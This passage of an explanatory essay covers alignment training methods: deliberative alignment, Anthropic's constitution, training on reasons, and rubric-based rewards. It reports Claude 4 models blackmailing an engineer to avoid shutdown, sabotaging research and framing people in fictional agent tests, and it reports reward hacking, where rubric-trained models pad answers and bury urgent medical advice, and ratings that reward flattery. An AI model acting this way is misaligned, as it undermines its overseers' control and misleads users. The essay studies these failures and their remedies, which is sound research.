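4. It applies reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can read the rules.

People write the rules but not the example answers. In OpenAI's illustration, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The o1 model decodes the request, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. A model trained only on examples of refusals might not connect those examples with a string of scrambled letters.

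OpenAI reports that o1 resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless ones, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But o1, unlike GPT-4o, also reasons before it answers, so this comparison can't show how much the rules contributed. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained weaker models on a stronger model's reasoning and traced unsafe behaviour that persisted after training back to the base model.

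Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. The first constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind the behaviour the company wants. Anthropic argues that a model needs those reasons to apply broad principles in new situations, though the document keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Claude itself uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour doesn't always match the text.

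### Reasons compared with examples

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether training a model on reasons carries over to new situations better than training it on examples. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios where they worked as agents with tools, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

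| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant always did the right thing in the examples for the second and third rows, but those in the third row more often explained why. The last row is more surprising, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, without using tools. This set matched the result of a set 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader test of misconduct.

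The reasons may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers gave the model extra instructions to get answers with more reasoning, and those instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways. In the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for the original failure supports part of LeCun's argument. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct used ordinary RLHF chat data, with no tool use. They think that outside this range the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. But closing the gap didn't require examples of every scenario. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%,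 even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

Explanations do not always help this much. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with written critiques of each step in its reasoning. Its answers followed users' preferences in 84.7% of cases, compared with 83.3% after supervised fine-tuning. On a second dataset, the figures were 68.8% and 66.9%.

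Principles also help only with what can be derived from them. A model that understands why honesty matters may be more willing to admit that it doesn't know how Kazakh law divides an estate, but it can't work out the answer by reasoning about honesty.

### Marking answers against a list of criteria

When no program can check an answer, developers can break the judgement into smaller ones. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

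sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A verifiable reward is a rubric with only one criterion, which a program can check.

In an example from Lambert's textbook, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The table applies a shortened version of the example's rubric, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights, to two invented answers. The first lists five real artefacts, two of them from the same culture. The second meets every request, but one of its artefacts doesn't exist.

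| Criterion | Weight | Repeats a culture | Makes up an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists exactly five artefacts | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Each comes from a different culture and period | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains their significance and mystery | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Is clear, accurate and well organised | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 67% | 90% |

The answer with the made-up artefact wins even if the judge spots the invention, and it scores 100% if the judge misses it. Only one of the ten criteria in Lambert's full rubric mentions accuracy, and that criterion is about clear organisation. A rubric for a question about obscure objects needs to give accuracy far more weight, and the judge needs a way to check it.

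### What experts add to a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In the rubric runs shown here, the judge gave each answer one overall rating based on the whole rubric, which worked better than adding up fixed weights for the individual criteria.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
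|---|---|
| AI rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models wrote rubrics about as useful as people's, but only when they were given a good answer to work from. The expert's main contribution was therefore knowing the answer, since turning it into criteria took no special skill. Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked less well, so each question needs its own.

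A model may be able to find the information needed to grade answers on its own. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models search for outside evidence and use it to write grading rubrics. Rubrics that the trained model wrote for itself matched or beat the ones supplied with the tests, although training became unstable after too many rounds. This could help with rare questions when a relevant source can be found.

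Where no such source exists, someone has to write the answer. For a feature in The Verge, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. Some write rubrics, some write ideal answers, and others grade the rubrics. One retail specialist was given eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. Mercor advertises average pay of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026), so even a three-and-a-half-hour task costs about $300. One such task for each of the 105 million extra kinds of question in the Zipf example would cost roughly $32 billion. Rubrics for the whole tail are therefore affordable only if machines write most of them or if what a model learns from them carries over to other kinds of question.

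### Do the gains carry over?

Gains from rubric training carry over to other questions to some extent, mostly within the same broad subject. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on science rubrics raised a model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, from 33.5% to 38.8%. That is about ten more questions right. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also found its largest gains on GPQA and smaller ones in mathematics.

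The results for instruction-following are weaker. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts with expert-checked criteria, and the judge cost only $12. Scores on a separate instruction-following test rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. On the rubrics themselves, style and format improved most, and the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

The *Rubric Dropout* runs showed that over-optimisation is a risk with rubrics too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and scored it with two sets of criteria. One set was of the kind used in training. The other, written by physicians and kept out of training, tested whether an answer got the important decision right for the user who asked.

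| | Criteria like those in training | Physicians' separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on the sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that an answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Before any training, the researchers had edited answers to see which changes raised the reward. Mentioning a concrete medical item without analysing it gained 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lost only 0.9.

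Their remedy was to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. Suppose a group gives equal weight to the decision to call an ambulance and an easy reminder to drink water, and the model gets the decision right 10% of the time. Adding the reminder then earns, on average, only a fifth of what it would in a simple sum. Once the model nearly always includes the reminder, getting the decision right earns about twice what it would in a sum. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer, for example, delays urgent care.

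Grouping recovered only part of the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers against both sets of criteria, so practising doctors might score them differently. On multiple-choice tests, the model trained on the sum of medical criteria fell from 65.2% to 62.6% on medical exam questions, while a separate model trained on science rubrics rose from 41.1% to 44.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Training on good rubrics can thus teach a model something general, but developers need a test that doesn't use the rubrics to confirm that it has. For questions with a checkable answer, developers can also combine rubric scores with a reward for correct answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which the combination beat either one alone.

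### Choosing what people rate

Companies can also get more from each human judgement. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and used those estimates to select the comparisons likely to be most informative. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. At $1.30 a label, that saves about $234,000. Other changes to the training contributed to the gain, such as updating the models continually as new choices came in. They expect a million labels to match a billion used in the ordinary way, but this thousandfold gain is an extrapolation from smaller runs.

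This approach finds only the gaps where the reward model is uncertain. A reward model that has learned to favour polished answers may prefer a polished falsehood with high confidence, and the comparison would never reach a person. The method also can't select a rare question that isn't among the available prompts.

Automated searches can find some confident errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* uses pairs of claims that can't both be true, such as that a town received its charter before 1300 and that it did not. If a model accepts both, it has made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing the date. But a model that accepts only the false claim passes the test. Eshra and colleagues' search for prompts that make models run on endlessly also needed no answer key, but it found strange strings rather than questions people ask.

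People also search for failures. Some of the workers in Dzieza's feature write "stumpers", requests that the current model can't handle, and a rubric for each. They find this difficult because models fail in unexpected places. A model might solve advanced physics problems but tell a traveller to change trains where two lines don't meet. When the retail specialist's time per task shrank, she began asking chatbots how to change her requests so that the chatbots couldn't answer them. Some of the ideas that a company pays people for may therefore come from its own models.

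### A loop that generalises, or one patch at a time?

Finding a failure is useful only if the fix also works on other questions. In the Zipf example, each kind of question beyond the 14 million most common accounts for less than one question in 300 million. At that rate, ChatGPT would have received at most about nine questions of each such kind a day in June 2025. As Chollet complains, a fix that works for only one such kind is practically worthless.

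Kutasov and colleagues describe a fix of this sort. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. After the narrow fix, a low score on the test no longer indicated good behaviour elsewhere.

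Training on the broader data fixed the same failure, even though the data did not resemble it. Anthropic now looks for the cause of a failure, tries several remedies and judges them on scenarios unlike the training data. Whether a loop generalises therefore depends on what developers do with the failures they find. Adding near-copies of a failure to the training set fixes only that case. If developers train on something different and keep the failure as a test, they can then test whether the model has learned more than that one case.

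Lambert describes an intermediate approach that the coding company Cursor used to train its Composer 2.5 model. During training, a judge checks the model's work against a list of common bugs. When the judge finds one, it inserts a hint, and the model learns to write without the hint what it would have written with it. One entry on the list can improve every program in which that bug might appear, but someone has to know about the bug to add it to the list.

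Failures reported by users need more care, because user ratings can also reward flattery, as they probably did with GPT-4o.

Facts are the hardest case for any such loop, because correcting the date of one medieval charter doesn't teach a model the date of another. But a model can carry over to new questions the habit of looking up a source or, as in the experiments that reward admissions of doubt, of declining to answer.

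### What people still have to do

| Remedy | Work left for people | Does the work grow with the number of rare questions? |
|---|---|---|
| AI raters | Check the judge against experts and rate what it can't judge | Yes, wherever the judge lacks knowledge or a source |
| Written principles | Write and explain the principles, and design tests on unfamiliar cases | Hardly, but principles don't supply facts |
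| Rubrics | Supply reference answers and check that higher scores mean better answers | Yes, unless a model can find a reliable source |
| Choosing what to rate | Judge the selected cases and work out why the model failed | Yes, but slowly if each fix helps with many questions |

A company that wanted better answers about Kazakh inheritance law could use all four methods by training the model to admit doubt and consult the legal code, having an AI judge compare answers with that code, and having a model draft the rubrics. It would still need a Kazakh lawyer to handle cases where the code is unclear and to check whether the AI judge had read it correctly. The lawyer might review a few hundred answers instead of writing many thousands, but a crowd worker without legal training could not do this work.
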